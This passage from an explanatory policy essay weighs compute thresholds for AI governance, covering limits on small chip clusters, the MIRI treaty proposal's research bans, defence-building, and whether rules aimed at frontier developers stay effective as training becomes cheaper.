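This works only for developers that announce their runs. To find the others, Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Rapid progress weakens this check, because a developer with much better methods looks the same as one that under-reports its compute. Distillation through a paid service weakens it too, because the developer can't measure the compute used on another company's chips.

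### Controlling small clusters

Regulators could also control chips directly to stop developers from secretly assembling enough of them. Sixteen H100s, the most that the MIRI proposal allows outside monitored facilities, cost about $500,000 in 2025. Six GB300s have roughly the same peak speed. At Nvidia's measured speed, the six GB300s would pass the proposed treaty's 10²² FLOP monitoring threshold in 12 days, but would need more than three years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The chip limit would make illegal runs impractical, but the approval of smaller runs would still depend partly on developers' honesty.

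The chip limit also goes out of date. The MIRI researchers calculate that if the compute needed falls threefold each year, the cluster size that inspectors must monitor falls at the same rate. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents would drop to a single H100 after about two and a half years, or after 14 months if the compute needed fell tenfold each year. People could eventually train dangerous models on ordinary home computers. The researchers doubt that governments could monitor them all and think it would be wrong to try.

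Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, recommend exempting small-scale computing from controls. They warn that monitoring chips can invade privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power in whoever runs the system. A limit of 16 chips would affect many organisations with no interest in advanced AI, and small sites are the hardest to find.

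Manufacturers could make the controls less intrusive by building powerful chips that run only approved code, as iPhones and game consoles do. But people who dislike the restrictions on those devices can buy an ordinary computer instead, and they would not have that option if the law required every AI chip to work this way. Chips already sold would also remain unrestricted.

### Restricting research

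If better methods cause the problem, governments could try to stop people from developing them. The MIRI researchers would ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. They call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea, but consider them necessary for three reasons:

- Steady progress makes any fixed threshold weaker each year.
- A single invention can have the effect of years of steady progress. They cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years at the threefold rate.
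- A completely different kind of AI might need far less compute than today's models, as Byrnes expects.

They think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, and inspectors would check that approved training runs used only methods on a permitted list.

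Barnett found that about half of the pretraining innovations he studied needed no more than eight H100s. Researchers could do that work on a cluster too small for the treaty to monitor, which suggests that enforcement would be difficult. However, many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large runs, so banning large-scale research might slow progress a good deal even if small projects continued.

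The ban would also have to cover training data. Patel and Han found that newer data reduced the compute needed more than newer recipes did, and collecting better text is hard to distinguish from ordinary work. A broader ban would stop more legitimate science, including research on making AI cheaper for hospitals or schools. The MIRI researchers cite existing government restrictions on some nuclear and chemical weapons research as a precedent, but far more people have a legitimate use for efficient software than for weapons designs.

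### Accepting diffusion and building defences

Helen Toner recommends using the time before a capability spreads to make society harder to attack. That approach does not rely on any of these controls, and it fits the evidence on open-weight models, which spread capabilities sooner than small training sites could.

The MIRI researchers reply that some technologies favour the attacker, possibly including biological weapons. Even where defenders eventually win, they might be vulnerable for a while. People may eventually be able to secure all critical computer systems, but AI will probably be able to attack them before that work is finished. The researchers think at least one new technology will almost certainly be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against.

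Governments can also keep compute rules while they improve defences. A threshold can help a government learn which capabilities are coming, and it can use the time before those capabilities spread to build defences.

### Whether rules aimed at the frontier keep their value

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest part of AI development to govern. Chips are physical objects that a few companies make, and a large training run uses thousands of them, whereas anyone can copy data, algorithms or a trained model. They list algorithmic and hardware progress among the limits of this approach, so their argument doesn't assume that compute thresholds last.

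The falling requirement weakens rules less when they cover only the largest developers. If those developers keep reaching dangerous capabilities first, overseeing them would address the most severe risks "at least for a time", according to Pilz, Heim and Brown. Lennart Heim co-wrote all four papers cited here in support of compute thresholds, so they are not independent judgements.

The record so far mostly supports compute thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI, not small developers, were the first to reach the cyber capabilities that worried governments in 2026. But Erben and colleagues wrote that thresholds would fail if developers began improving existing models through post-training instead of training larger ones. They saw no sign of this then, but OpenAI later trained GPT-5, one of the strongest models of its time, with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's speculative estimate puts GPT-5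 below the California and New York thresholds. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs for GPT-6, so GPT-5 may prove to be an exception.

The argument about the frontier does not apply to a treaty that stops the frontier from advancing. Under the MIRI proposal, the largest developers could no longer stay ahead by training bigger models, so everyone else would gradually catch up and then pass the level of capability the treaty was meant to prevent. This is why the proposed treaty needs restrictions on research and the EU's rules do not.

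The drafters also want a halt that could last for decades. Without the research restrictions, the compute needed for a given capability would fall 58-fold in ten years even at 1.5-fold a year, the slow end of the published estimates. A run just under the treaty's 10²⁴ FLOP ban could then produce a model that would take 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today, nearly as much as OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-5.
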